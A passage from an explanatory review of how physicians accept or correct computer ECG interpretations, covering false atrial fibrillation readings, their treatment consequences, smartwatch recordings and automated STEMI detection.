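Warnings about computer readings usually single out trainees and physicians outside cardiology. Chiu and colleagues call automation bias a concern "particularly for less experienced doctors". Experience seems to protect readers of other tests somewhat from wrong suggestions. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, very experienced radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The evidence for ECGs is weaker. The cardiology fellows in Brno agreed with fewer false proposals than the other fellows, but Novotny and colleagues could not rule out chance.

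Inexperienced physicians also make more errors than experienced ones when they have no computer reading. In a review of 78 studies, as summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, average accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. Residents who leave a false computer reading uncorrected would therefore sometimes have made the same error on their own.

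### The same false readings and three groups of physicians

Anh, Krishnan and Bogun (2006), in *Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis*, compared physicians on real errors. They used 442 ECGs that the software had falsely labelled atrial fibrillation, and counted how often each group corrected the label:

| | Ordered the ECG | Overread the ECG |
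|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 94% | 72% |
| Other physicians | 71% | – |

Specialty alone cannot explain these figures, because cardiologists who only overread the tracings did no better than non-cardiologists who had ordered them. According to Emergency Medicine Cases' teaching page *ECG Computer interpretation errors*, overreading cardiologists who are not involved in a patient's care are more likely to accept the computer's interpretation. In this study, that was true only when they were compared with cardiologists who had ordered the ECG.

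The 94% correction rate for cardiologists probably rests on a small part of the sample. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) had already described the same ECGs in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, where ordering physicians of all kinds corrected the computer's label in 76% of patients (all but 92 of 382). Rates of 94% for cardiologists and 71% for other physicians average 76% if cardiologists ordered about a fifth of the ECGs, or roughly 95 of the 442, and left about six uncorrected. This estimate is rough because the earlier paper counts patients and the later one counts ECGs. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points between the two groups.

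Anh and colleagues concluded that knowing the patient helps physicians correct the computer. A cardiologist at the bedside may have felt a regular pulse, watched the monitor or known that the patient has had extra beats for years. An overreader usually has none of this. However, the other ordering physicians also knew their patients, and they corrected only 71%. If the explanation is right, knowing the patient mainly helps physicians who can already read a difficult rhythm.

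Other explanations are possible. A cardiologist who ordered the ECG has to decide on treatment, which is a strong reason to look carefully. An overreader works through many tracings, and the computer is right about most of them. Even in this sample, 81% of its atrial fibrillation labels were correct.

The groups may also have read different tracings. The ordering cardiologists' 94% correction rate covers only their own patients, while the overreaders presumably read everyone's ECGs. If the cardiologists' patients had clearer P waves, the cardiologists would have done better even without knowing more about those patients. The overreaders' correction rate on the same patients' ECGs would show how much of the gap comes from the tracings.

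A correction may mean different things for overreaders and ordering physicians. An overreader corrects a reading by changing the report. Bogun and colleagues reviewed medical records to determine whether ordering physicians had corrected the reading, and those records may reflect what a physician learned later, for example from a second ECG.

Because all of these physicians could see the computer's text, the rates do not show how many of the uncorrected errors it caused.

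### Correction rates elsewhere

Physicians outside hospitals may correct the computer less often. Lindow and colleagues studied Swedish health centres, where the records contained the primary care physician's interpretation of 77 ECGs that the computer had falsely labelled atrial fibrillation or flutter. The physicians corrected 41 of these (53%). They consulted a cardiologist about nine, and the cardiologist's answer led to a correction every time. If those nine are among the 41, the primary care physicians corrected 32 of the other 68 (47%) on their own.

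Nine out of nine is higher than the 72% for overreading cardiologists, but the sample is small. Cardiologists who corrected 72% of false readings would get nine in a row right about 5% of the time. More importantly, a physician who asks for a second opinion probably already doubts the printout, and being asked prompts the cardiologist to look hard at the rhythm, while an overreader gets no such prompt.

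Hospital studies have found higher correction rates. Lindow and colleagues quote a rate of 85% from *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012). That study's abstract gives a different figure, with 17 of the wrong readings (7.8%) left uncorrected, but this count includes atrial fibrillation that the computer missed and excludes errors that a repeat ECG put right. The Swedish centres and the two hospitals each used a different program, so the false readings may also have differed in how hard they were to detect. Lindow and colleagues thought several of theirs were hard to detect.

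### How much a clinical history helps

Experiments on clinical histories can test part of Anh's explanation. For *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation* (1999), Hatala, Norman and Brooks gave 10 ECGs to 30 final-year medical students, 15 residents and 15 university cardiologists. Each ECG came with no history, a short history that suggested the correct diagnosis, or one that suggested the most plausible wrong diagnosis. A correct history raised accuracy by 4% to 12%, depending on the level of training. A misleading one lowered it by 19% among students, 25% among residents and only 5% among cardiologists. The histories also changed which features of the tracing the participants reported seeing.

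This is the best evidence that expertise protects physicians from a false suggestion about an ECG, although the suggestion came from a patient's history, not a computer. With 15 cardiologists and 10 ECGs, the 5% is only a few answers.

A larger experiment did not find the same protection. Cruz, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of clinical history on accuracy of electrocardiograph interpretation among doctors*, tested 132 emergency doctors at four Sydney hospitals on 30 ECGs. A helpful history raised scores by 42% and a misleading one lowered them by 34%, with no significant difference between senior and junior doctors (p = 0.21). The statistical model implies these average scores out of 10:

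| | Misleading history | No history | Helpful history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 4.1 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| Junior doctors | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

Senior doctors given a misleading history did about as well as junior doctors given none. The misleading history lowered the seniors' scores by more points than the juniors' because the seniors scored higher without it. Cruz and colleagues suggest that they found no protective effect of expertise because most of their senior doctors were registrars, who are still in specialist training.

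Knowing the patient can help a physician catch a computer error, but it can also make the error more convincing. An 80-year-old with palpitations and a previous stroke fits the usual picture of atrial fibrillation but may have sinus rhythm with early beats. If the computer reads this rhythm as atrial fibrillation, the history supports the false reading, and the ordering physician has more reason to believe it than an overreader who knows nothing about the patient.

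Knowing the patient's history also seems to help less with rhythms than with other findings. Viljoen, Millar and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, gave 176 students and residents in Cape Town a multiple-choice test on 25 ECGs, then immediately repeated it with a description of each patient. The residents improved by only about 3 percentage points on the rhythm questions, but by far more on some others, rising from 68.5% to 94.4% on pericarditis and from 53.7% to 83.3% on high potassium. Fast atrial fibrillation was an exception among the rhythms, with residents' accuracy rising from 55.6% to 75.9%, although senior students' accuracy fell from 60.0% to 50.9%. Because the descriptions always came second, some of the gains may reflect practice.

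Given these results, the patient's history probably doesn't account for most of the 22-point difference between Anh's two groups of cardiologists. But a physician working from a written description lacks much of what is available at the bedside, including the pulse, the monitor and the chance to repeat the ECG.

Clinical information about the patient may not help cardiologists much. In *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 19 doctors in Tianjin read 50 difficult ECGs. Two weeks later, the doctors read the same ECGs again with a summary of each patient's diagnoses, test results and drugs. The 14 trainees' accuracy rose from 24.3% to 30.9%. The five cardiologists' accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.2%, but that gain could be due to chance.

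Guo and colleagues were surprised that the cardiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the trainees did, on average 7.2 times each compared with 4.0. But the cardiologists started with more right answers, about 23 compared with about 12, so each group lost roughly a third. Nobody reread the ECGs without the summary, and some of the changes would probably have happened anyway.

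### What physicians delete and what they add

Anh's study covers one false diagnosis, whereas Chiu and colleagues' edit rate of 31.3% covers the whole printout. They counted any difference between the computer's text and the final report as an edit. The 104 physicians in their study, at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, edited 49,889 reports in all.

Physicians often deleted the computer's diagnoses of old heart attacks. According to the paper, they removed "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the automated reports that contained it, and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. The denominators include only edited reports, since the reports with and without each term add up to 49,889, the number of reports edited. Physicians edited 31.3% of all reports, so if unedited reports contained "anterior infarct" just as often, physicians removed it from only about 14% of all the reports that had it (44.6%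 × 31.3%). Edited reports probably contained it more often, in which case the true figure is between 14% and 44.6%.

The balance between deletions and additions does not depend on that denominator:

| Group of terms | Times removed | Times added |
|---|---|---|
| Ischemia and heart attacks | 7,290 | 869 |
| Premature beats | 2,522 | 1,158 |
| Conduction disorders | 3,972 | 2,183 |
| Enlarged or thickened chambers | 1,696 | 1,446 |
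| Measurements and wave patterns | 3,979 | 4,721 |
| Abnormal rhythms | 4,971 | 6,589 |
| Pacemakers | 659 | 2,195 |

Physicians removed ischemia terms 7,290 times and added them 869 times, a ratio of more than eight to one. Rewording explains little of this difference. Replacing one listed ischemia term with another counts as both a removal and an addition, so at most 869 of the removals can be one-for-one replacements.

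The obvious explanation is that the software reports too many heart attacks, and GE Healthcare acknowledges that 12SL tends to overcall. A physician who knows from an ultrasound that the patient's heart moves normally has good reason to delete "cannot rule out anterior infarct".

The other possibility is that physicians check the statements on the page and seldom search for what is missing. In the Polish study by Kraik and colleagues, whose readers did not see the computer's text, the computer missed signs of ischemia or a heart attack on 43 ECGs and falsely reported them on 31. If the software in Los Angeles made the two errors in the same proportion, and all 7,290 removals were justified, it also missed about 10,000 such findings, yet physicians added only 869. The patients and definitions differed too much to take the 10,000 literally, but physicians in Los Angeles removed about eight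 findings for each one they added, whereas correcting the errors in the Polish study would have required more additions than removals.

In the other rows of the table, physicians added rhythm and pacemaker terms more often than they removed them. This seems to count against the second explanation, but many of these additions may still have been prompted by something on the page. Every report needs a rhythm, so a physician who deletes a false "atrial fibrillation" will usually write another rhythm in its place. Physicians most often added "prolonged QT interval" (2,565 times), and the machine prints the QT interval as a number at the top of the page even when it prints no statement about it. Pacemaker terms are harder to explain this way. "Electronic ventricular pacemaker" appeared in 446 of the edited reports before review and in 2,036 afterwards, so physicians do add a finding when the software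 regularly misses it and they know to look for it.

There is therefore good evidence of over-calling, and physicians probably also overlook some of the computer's omissions. To measure the second effect, new readers would have to interpret ECGs on which the computer printed no ischemia term, without seeing the computer's text.

### Edit rates by experience and by year

Chiu and colleagues report that physicians edited more as their experience increased, but the editing rates they give do not rise steadily. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%.

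The high rate in the middle of the experience range may reflect a few physicians' habits. Eight physicians supplied 80,000 of the ECGs, 10,000 each, and the researchers had excluded some physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports. If an experience group had 25,000 ECGs, 10,000 of them from one physician who edited 70%, and everyone else in the group edited 25%, that one physician would raise the group's rate from 25% to 43%. The small p-value for the difference between the groups (p < 0.0001) does not rule this out, because the test treats thousands of reports by one physician as independent.

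The edit rate also fell over the years, from 42.2% in 2011 and 2012 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may be the reason. Their counts of program versions allow a check:

| Years | Reports edited | Most common version of 12SL |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 42.2% | 20 (62% of reports) |
| 2013–2014 | 30.9% | 22 (44%) |
| 2015–2016 | 47.6% | 22 (88%) |
| 2017–2018 | 39.4% | 22 (72%) |
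| 2019–2020 | 21.7% | 22 (65%) |
| 2021–2022 | 25.6% | 23 (51%) |
| 2023 | 18.4% | 23 (98%) |

The largest fall in the editing rate came between 2015–2016 and 2019–2020, when version 22 was the most common. Version 23 produced only 14% of the reports in 2019–2020. Even if physicians had edited none of those, they would have edited about 25% of the rest, roughly half the rate of four years earlier, so new software cannot explain most of the fall. Different physicians may have been reading, the hospital's practices may have changed, or the same physicians may have come to accept more of the computer's readings. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for staff turnover or changing practices. Version 23 may well have contributed to the low rate in 2023, but so may physicians' greater acceptance of the computer's readings, and a better program could itself lead them to check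 less.

### Edits and errors

Some edits only change the phrasing. The eight busiest readers removed pacemaker terms from 76.0% of the edited reports that contained them, while the other physicians did so in 51.3%. Personal style probably explains part of this difference.

The physician can also be wrong. Perrichot, Vaittinada Ayar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, had cardiologists reread 905 ECGs from French emergency services without seeing the emergency physicians' answers. The cardiologists disagreed with the emergency physicians on 296. An ECG expert agreed with the cardiologists on 150 of these, with the emergency physicians on 81 and with neither on 65. The cardiologists knew only why the patient had come, and for about a third of the ECGs they didn't know that either. If their readings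 had been final, they would have replaced a correct interpretation with a wrong one in more than a quarter of the disagreements, judging by the expert's answers.

An unedited report may equally contain an error that nobody corrected. The overreading cardiologists in Anh's study left 28% of the false readings of atrial fibrillation in place, and a study like Chiu's would count those readings as accepted. Two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 reports, show how little the edit rate reveals by itself:

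| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong computer readings | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong readings that physicians correct | 288 (72%) | 90 (90%) |
| Correct readings that physicians reword | 25 | 223 |
| Edited reports | 313 | 313 |
| Wrong readings left in the record | 112 | 10 |

Both hospitals have Chiu's edit rate of 31.3%. Hospital A has four times as many wrong readings as Hospital B and leaves 11 times as many in its patients' records.

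## False atrial fibrillation readings and the treatment that follows

A false reading of atrial fibrillation harms a patient only if someone acts on it, and physicians do treat atrial fibrillation because it can lead to a stroke. When the atria don't contract properly, clots can form in them, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Carleton (2026) reports in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that atrial fibrillation plays a part in at least 12% of ischemic strokes, which result from a blocked artery. Anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke substantially, but Lindow and colleagues cite rates of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds a year for every 100 people who take them. The benefit outweighs that risk for patients who have atrial fibrillation and a high risk of stroke, but a patient whose sinus rhythm with a few early beats was misread as atrial fibrillation runs the risk of bleeding without the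 benefit.

Treatment can start quickly. Mathews, summarising a 2026 comparison of guidelines for emergency physicians, writes that a patient with new atrial fibrillation who qualifies for an anticoagulant should get a 14- to 30-day prescription.

### Three reviews of patient records

Three teams have searched for false computer readings of atrial fibrillation and looked up what happened to the patients. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, by Bogun and colleagues, and the review by Bae and colleagues cover hospitals. Lindow and colleagues cover primary care, and they count atrial flutter together with fibrillation because physicians make the same decisions about anticoagulants for both.

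| | Bogun and colleagues, 2004 | Bae and colleagues, 2012 | Lindow and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | GE Marquette | Philips | University of Glasgow |
| Printed readings of atrial fibrillation | 2,298 ECGs | 938 ECGs | 988 patients |
| False readings | 442 (19%) | 98 (10%) | 89 (9%) |
| Errors left uncorrected | 92 of 382 patients (24%) | 17 of 217 errors (8%) | 36 of 77 patients (47%) |

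In the 2004 review, 382 of the 1,085 patients (35%) had at least one false reading. The rate counted by ECG is lower, at 19%, because people with lasting atrial fibrillation tend to have many ECGs, and each adds another correct reading. Lindow and colleagues used only one ECG from each patient, so their 9% is more comparable to the 35%, although a patient with several ECGs has more chances of a false reading. Bae and colleagues report a rate of 9.3%, but the total they divide by includes 119 ECGs on which the computer missed atrial fibrillation. Their 17 uncorrected errors also include both false and missed diagnoses of atrial fibrillation.

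When the ordering physician did not correct a false reading, treatment often followed. In the 2004 review, 39 of the 92 patients (42%) received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Bae and colleagues also found inappropriate tests or treatments, but no serious consequences.

### From 13,011 patients to 12 prescriptions

The Swedish data provide counts for every step from the ECG to the prescription. The region's 31 health centres serve about 200,000 people and store all their ECGs in one system. They recorded 15,799 ECGs from January to June 2016.

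| Step | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had an ECG | 13,011 | |
| Computer printed atrial fibrillation or flutter | 988 | 7.6% of the 13,011 |
| Experts found neither rhythm | 89 | 9.0% of the 988 |
| Record contained the physician's own interpretation | 77 | 87% of the 89 |
| Physician accepted the false reading | 36 | 47% of the 77 |
| Patient started an anticoagulant because of it | 12 | 33% of the 36 |

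The team could not retrieve the records of four patients, and eight other records contained no interpretation by the physician.

The 12 patients who took an anticoagulant by mistake were a third of those whose physician accepted a false reading, but only 1.2% of those with a printed reading of atrial fibrillation or flutter, and about one in 1,100 of everyone who had an ECG. Over the same six months, that reading was correct for 899 patients, about 75 for each of the 12. This ratio overstates the software's benefit, because many of the 899 probably already knew about their atrial fibrillation.

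Some of the other 24 patients may have had too low a risk of stroke to need an anticoagulant, or may have been taking one for another reason. The team counted a treatment only if the false diagnosis was the only reason for it. Because of the errors, physicians also sent ten patients to an emergency department and one for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal rhythm, and unnecessarily referred five for an ultrasound of the heart. About half of the patients with a false reading were at a scheduled routine visit, and only 3% had palpitations.

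None of the 12 patients had a major bleed, but this is weak reassurance. At the rates Lindow and colleagues cite, 12 people taking the drug for a full year would have 0.3 to 0.5 major bleeds in total on average, so the most likely result is none even if the drug is as dangerous for these patients as for any others.

### A diagnosis that is hard to disprove

Five of the 12 patients later got a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. The other seven apparently kept the wrong one. Lindow and colleagues warn that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and influence later treatment.

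A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is especially likely to persist. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, the condition is often intermittent, or paroxysmal, and often causes no symptoms. A later ECG showing sinus rhythm does not refute the diagnosis, because patients with paroxysmal atrial fibrillation also have sinus rhythm between episodes. In the 2004 review, 43 patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation based on the computer's error. To remove such a diagnosis, someone has to find the original tracing and read it again.

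Shared electronic records can spread the error further. *Influenza Infection, Newly Diagnosed Atrial Fibrillation, and One-Year Mortality in Hospitalized Adults* describes the system at Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, where hospital and primary care physicians update the same list of a patient's diagnoses. Hospital physicians are supposed to review the patient's earlier ECGs before adding atrial fibrillation, which should stop some false entries. The researchers accepted a single entry as proof of the diagnosis and had no ECGs to check it against.

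Diagnosis codes for atrial fibrillation are often wrong. *Ivabradine and Atrial Fibrillation Incidence* cites positive predictive values of 55% to 90% for these codes, depending on the setting and on where in the record the code appears, so 10% to 45% of the coded diagnoses would be false. It is unknown how many of these began with an incorrect computer reading, since clerical mistakes and physicians' own misreadings also produce false codes.

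The longer the error goes uncorrected, the longer the patient takes the drug. If the bleeding rate stayed constant, a patient who took an anticoagulant for ten years would have a 25% to 35% chance of a major bleed, though some of that risk would exist without the drug. A false reading can also lead to a procedure. *When the ECG Misleads* (Aboulmaaty, 2026) describes a patient who had a catheter ablation, in which a physician destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop an arrhythmia. The "atrial fibrillation" on the patient's portable recorder turned out to be electrical interference.

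### What the patients really had

Most false readings of atrial fibrillation in the Swedish review came from an irregular sinus rhythm, as the rule for the diagnosis would lead one to expect. False readings of flutter had other causes:

| Correct rhythm | Computer printed fibrillation | Computer printed flutter |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm with premature beats | 40 | 4 |
| Sinus rhythm, irregular for another reason | 7 | 1 |
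| Undisturbed sinus rhythm | 2 | 12 |
| Second-degree heart block | 6 | 0 |
| Other fast rhythm from above the ventricles | 3 | 9 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 1 | 0 |
| Paced atria with premature beats | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 62 | 27 |

Some of these rhythms are dangerous in themselves. A physician who accepted "atrial fibrillation" for the patient with ventricular tachycardia would have missed an emergency. Heart block carries a different risk, because drugs that physicians use to slow the heart rate in atrial fibrillation can make a block worse.

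Bae and colleagues found that false readings were more likely when the baseline was noisy or the heart rate was 60 or below. The link with slow heart rates is a little surprising because De Bie and colleagues found more false positives at fast rates. The two teams tested different programs on different patients, and a 10-second recording of a slow heart contains fewer beats from which to judge the rhythm.

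Of the computer's 80 flutter readings, 27 (34%) were false, compared with 62 of its 908 fibrillation readings (7%). Confusion between the two rhythms does not explain the difference, because all 89 patients with a false reading had neither. The error rate was higher for flutter partly because real flutter is uncommon. The software gave less than half as many false readings of flutter as of fibrillation, but it gave only 53 correct flutter readings, compared with 846 for fibrillation.

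Physicians also find atrial flutter hard to diagnose. Shiyovich, Wolak and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial flutter and atrial fibrillation from a surface electrocardiogram*, had two senior cardiologists re-read the ECGs of 268 patients who had left internal medicine wards with one of the two diagnoses. The internists were right in 86% of their fibrillation diagnoses and 55% of their flutter diagnoses. Of the 37 patients who really had flutter, the internists had misdiagnosed 25. Most of their errors were mix-ups between the two rhythms, which matter less for decisions about anticoagulants. Twelve of the 268 patients (4.5%) had neither rhythm.

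*Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* reports almost the same figures. Of 76 health professionals, 86% recognised atrial fibrillation and 55% recognised flutter. Flutter is harder to recognise partly because its waves sometimes reach the ventricles at irregular intervals, which makes the heartbeat look like fibrillation. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, this frequently misleads both rule-based and deep-learning software.

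### What physicians would have diagnosed on their own

Swedish physicians accepted 47% of the false readings, but that figure is only an upper limit on the computer's influence. Every physician in the record reviews had the computer's text, so we can't tell how many would have made the same mistake without it.

An English screening trial called SAFE offers a rough comparison. For Mant, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners*, general practitioners and practice nurses read ECGs from people aged 65 or over without the computer's text or any clinical information. Cardiologists supplied the correct answers and disagreed with each other on only seven of about 2,600 tracings. The results for 12-lead ECGs were:

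| | Atrial fibrillation detected | Atrial fibrillation falsely diagnosed in other patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 83% | 0.9% | 90% |
| General practitioners | 80% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Practice nurses | 77% | 14.9% | 27% |

The general practitioners falsely diagnosed atrial fibrillation about nine times as often as the software did. A record review that starts from false printouts finds every patient whom the computer's text may have harmed, but none of those for whom a correct "sinus rhythm" stopped a physician from diagnosing atrial fibrillation. The Swedish physicians, who had the software, accepted 36 false readings. Without it, they would have made about 1,000 false diagnoses among the roughly 12,000 patients who did not have the arrhythmia, if they had erred at the English rate.

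The estimate of 1,000 false diagnoses is surely too high. The English practitioners received about 100 tracings at once and had only to decide whether each one showed atrial fibrillation or flutter. Physicians given that task look for the diagnosis and may suspect it too readily. Individual general practitioners called anywhere from 0% to 44% of other rhythms atrial fibrillation, and two did better than the software. But even a tenth of the English rate would have produced more than the 36 false diagnoses.

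The same data suggest how often physicians make the computer's error independently. The software falsely diagnosed atrial fibrillation in ten cases that a general practitioner also read, and the general practitioner made the same error in three of them. The general practitioners' error rate on the other tracings without atrial fibrillation was 8%, so tracings that mislead the software seem more likely to mislead physicians too. If 30% of the Swedish physicians would have misread their tracings unaided, the printed text would account for 17 percentage points of the 47% who accepted it. With only ten cases, however, the true rate of unaided error on such tracings could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and at the upper end the text would account for none of the 47%.

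The record reviews also omit correct readings that physicians overruled. Smith, in *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, quotes a study he published in 2019 that makes an estimate possible. Experts re-read 500 ECGs on which at least one of two programs had diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The conventional program, Veritas, was right on 80.2% of them, and the physicians who overread it were right on 90.0%. Where Veritas was wrong, the physicians were right 62% of the time. Together these figures imply the following:

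| | ECGs | Final reading right | Final reading wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas right | 401 | 389 | 12 |
| Veritas wrong | 99 | 61 | 38 |

The physicians corrected about 61 errors and introduced about 12. Smith takes the 62% as evidence that the computer's text harmed the overreading, but his study had no unaided readings for comparison.

### Atrial fibrillation that the computer misses

A patient whose atrial fibrillation is missed may have a stroke that an anticoagulant might have prevented. Misses were more common than false reports in the hospital that Bae and colleagues studied. The computer missed atrial fibrillation on 119 of the 959 ECGs that showed it (12.4%) and falsely reported it on 98 others. When it missed the condition, it usually printed sinus tachycardia or another fast rhythm instead, and it was more likely to do so when the heart was beating fast or the atrial activity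 was faint. In the SAFE trial, the software missed 36 of 215 cases (17%), ten of them because it gave no rhythm diagnosis.

Bogun and Lindow started from printed readings of atrial fibrillation, so their reviews contain no missed cases. If the software in Sweden missed 9% of cases, as in Poon's study, the 899 correct readings there imply about 90 missed cases. At the SAFE rate, there would be about 180. Either way, the health centres probably had at least as many missed cases as false readings, of which there were 89.

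It is harder to judge how many of these errors harm patients. The 85% correction rate quoted for false readings at Bae's hospital would leave about 15 uncorrected. There were 17 uncorrected errors in total, so only about two of the 119 missed cases would have stayed missed. Hospital patients often have several ECGs, and the 1,057 in this analysis came from 409 people, so a second ECG could correct an error in the first. A patient who has only one ECG at a routine visit does not have that protection.

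A physician's independent reading would find some of the cases that the software misses. In SAFE, the general practitioners recognised atrial fibrillation in 8 of the 16 cases that the software had missed. Mant and colleagues calculated that if a positive answer from either the software or the general practitioner counted as a diagnosis, detection would rise to 92%. However, the practitioners' false positives would also count, and 9% of the people without atrial fibrillation would receive the diagnosis.

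Smith describes a case in which the physician who checked the ECG, unlike these practitioners, had seen the words "sinus rhythm" on the page. While reviewing stored ECGs, Smith found one from a woman in hospital with sepsis that the computer had labelled "sinus rhythm". In lead V1 he saw three regular atrial waves for every QRS complex, which he took for slow atrial flutter. He phoned her physician, who ordered another ECG. The computer read this one as sinus rhythm too, and a different physician overread it and confirmed the reading before Smith saw it. Smith thought it was probably atrial fibrillation, and a later recording showed atrial fibrillation clearly. He blames the computer's text for the overreader's error. That is plausible, although Ken Grauer, commenting on the case, points out that the rhythm on the second ECG was not very irregular and that some deflections almost looked like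 P waves.

### Newer software and smartwatches

Recent figures for hospital software, from Chiu and colleagues, run to the end of 2023 but group atrial fibrillation with other abnormal rhythms. Physicians deleted terms for these rhythms from 28% of the edited reports that contained them. If unedited reports contained the terms equally often, physicians deleted them from about 9% of all reports that contained them. That is close to the rates of false readings that Bae and Lindow found, although not every deletion corrects an error.

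*Consult requests by emergency department (ED) or medical teams* (Stoneman, Colbert and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 requests for advice that a specialist cardiology nurse at a Dublin hospital received over six months. The nurse judged that the software had falsely reported atrial fibrillation in 19 of them. The hospital's ordinary error rate must be lower, because a busy emergency department sees many patients who really have atrial fibrillation, and its physicians presumably manage most of them without asking for advice. But the study does show that hospital teams can pass a false reading to a specialist as a confirmed diagnosis.

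Patients now also bring their own readings to physicians. Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, sent 196 Israeli primary care physicians 40 single-lead Apple Watch recordings. Half showed atrial fibrillation and half sinus rhythm, and the watch had misclassified ten of the 20 recordings in each group. The physicians saw the watch's classification and a description of a 70-year-old man with palpitations.

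The physicians identified 74% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation. Their odds of missing it were 32 times higher when the watch's reading was wrong. If that ratio applied to the raw answers, they missed atrial fibrillation on about 49% of the recordings that the watch got wrong and 3% of those it got right. Nobody interpreted the recordings without seeing the watch's reading, so this gap, like the published drops from Brno, does not measure only the harm from wrong readings. Some of the gap may also arise because the watch erred on tracings that were harder to interpret, although the analysis adjusted for features such as noise.

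False diagnoses were less common than the odds ratios suggest. The physicians called 13.2% of the sinus rhythm recordings atrial fibrillation. Even if all these errors were on recordings that the watch had mislabelled, the physicians would have agreed with only 26% of its false readings, compared with 47% for the false printouts in Sweden. They could also answer that they would consult a colleague, and they had reason to be suspicious because half the watch's readings were wrong. Physicians who often saw watch recordings had less than half the odds of missing atrial fibrillation, but years of clinical experience made no difference.

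## Computer detection of heart attacks in ambulances and emergency departments

Few printed diagnoses lead to treatment as quickly as STEMI. The patient goes straight to a catheterization laboratory, where a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the blocked coronary artery and opens the artery with a balloon. *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion in Non‐ST‐Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports that guidelines allow two hours for this, with clot-dissolving drugs as the alternative. A patient who has a heart attack without enough ST elevation is diagnosed with non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction (NSTEMI) and often waits until the next day or longer for catheterization.

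If the software misses a STEMI and nobody else notices it, heart muscle dies while the patient waits. If it reports a STEMI that isn't there, a team can be called out unnecessarily, often at night. Pilbery, Teare and colleagues (2016) add in *The Recognition of STEMI by Paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation* that false referrals may contribute to staff burnout and take patients past their local emergency department to a more distant hospital. Many of these decisions begin in an ambulance. In 2013/14, ambulances brought in more than 85% of the patients in England, Wales and Belfast who had treatment to reopen an artery.

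### The STEMI criteria in software

The usual criteria are those of the Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, an international consensus document from 2018. The ST segment is measured at the J point, where the QRS complex ends, and two neighbouring leads must show at least this much elevation:

| Leads | Patient | Minimum elevation |
|---|---|---|
| V2 and V3 | Man under 40 | 2.5 mm |
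| V2 and V3 | Man of 40 or over | 2 mm |
| V2 and V3 | Woman | 1.5 mm |
| All other standard leads | Anyone | 1 mm |

The limits are higher in V2 and V3 because many healthy people, especially young men, have some elevation there.

In principle, a program that has measured the ST level in every lead only has to check whether two neighbouring leads reach the limits. The result can depend on the age and sex that the crew entered. One tracing in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* had 2 millimetres of elevation in V2 and 1.5 in V3. That meets the criteria for a woman but not for a man of any age, and the researchers could not classify the tracing because the case report gave neither age nor sex.

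Some services use simpler limits. The ambulance software in the Rotterdam region requires 2 millimetres of ST elevation in two adjacent anterior leads or 1 millimetre in two other leads, according to *e-Transmission of ECGs for expert consultation results in improved triage and treatment*. The tracing with 2 and 1.5 millimetres would not count as a STEMI under that rule, even in a woman.

Programs may also contain tests to exclude harmless causes of ST elevation. For example, a program can compare the elevation with the height of the T wave, which tends to be tall in early repolarization. But a very tall T wave can also be the only sign of a newly blocked artery, as *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence Electrocardiogram Model* points out, so this test can make the program miss a real heart attack. A tracing can therefore meet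 the STEMI criteria without the program printing that diagnosis. In the series that included the unclassifiable case, conventional software labelled 57 tracings "normal" or "otherwise normal", and four of those met the STEMI criteria.

### Missed and false STEMIs

Bhalla and colleagues tested GE's 12SL program, running on a LIFEPAK 12 ambulance monitor, on 200 ECGs, half of them from patients with a STEMI. The program identified 58 of the 100 STEMIs (58% sensitivity) and gave no false alarms on the other 100 ECGs (100% specificity). Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues (2021) report in *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* that the most common printouts in the missed cases were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed".

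Neither printout rules out a heart attack. The first is a reason to record the ECG again. The second is correct but incomplete, and it gives the crew no reason to hurry.

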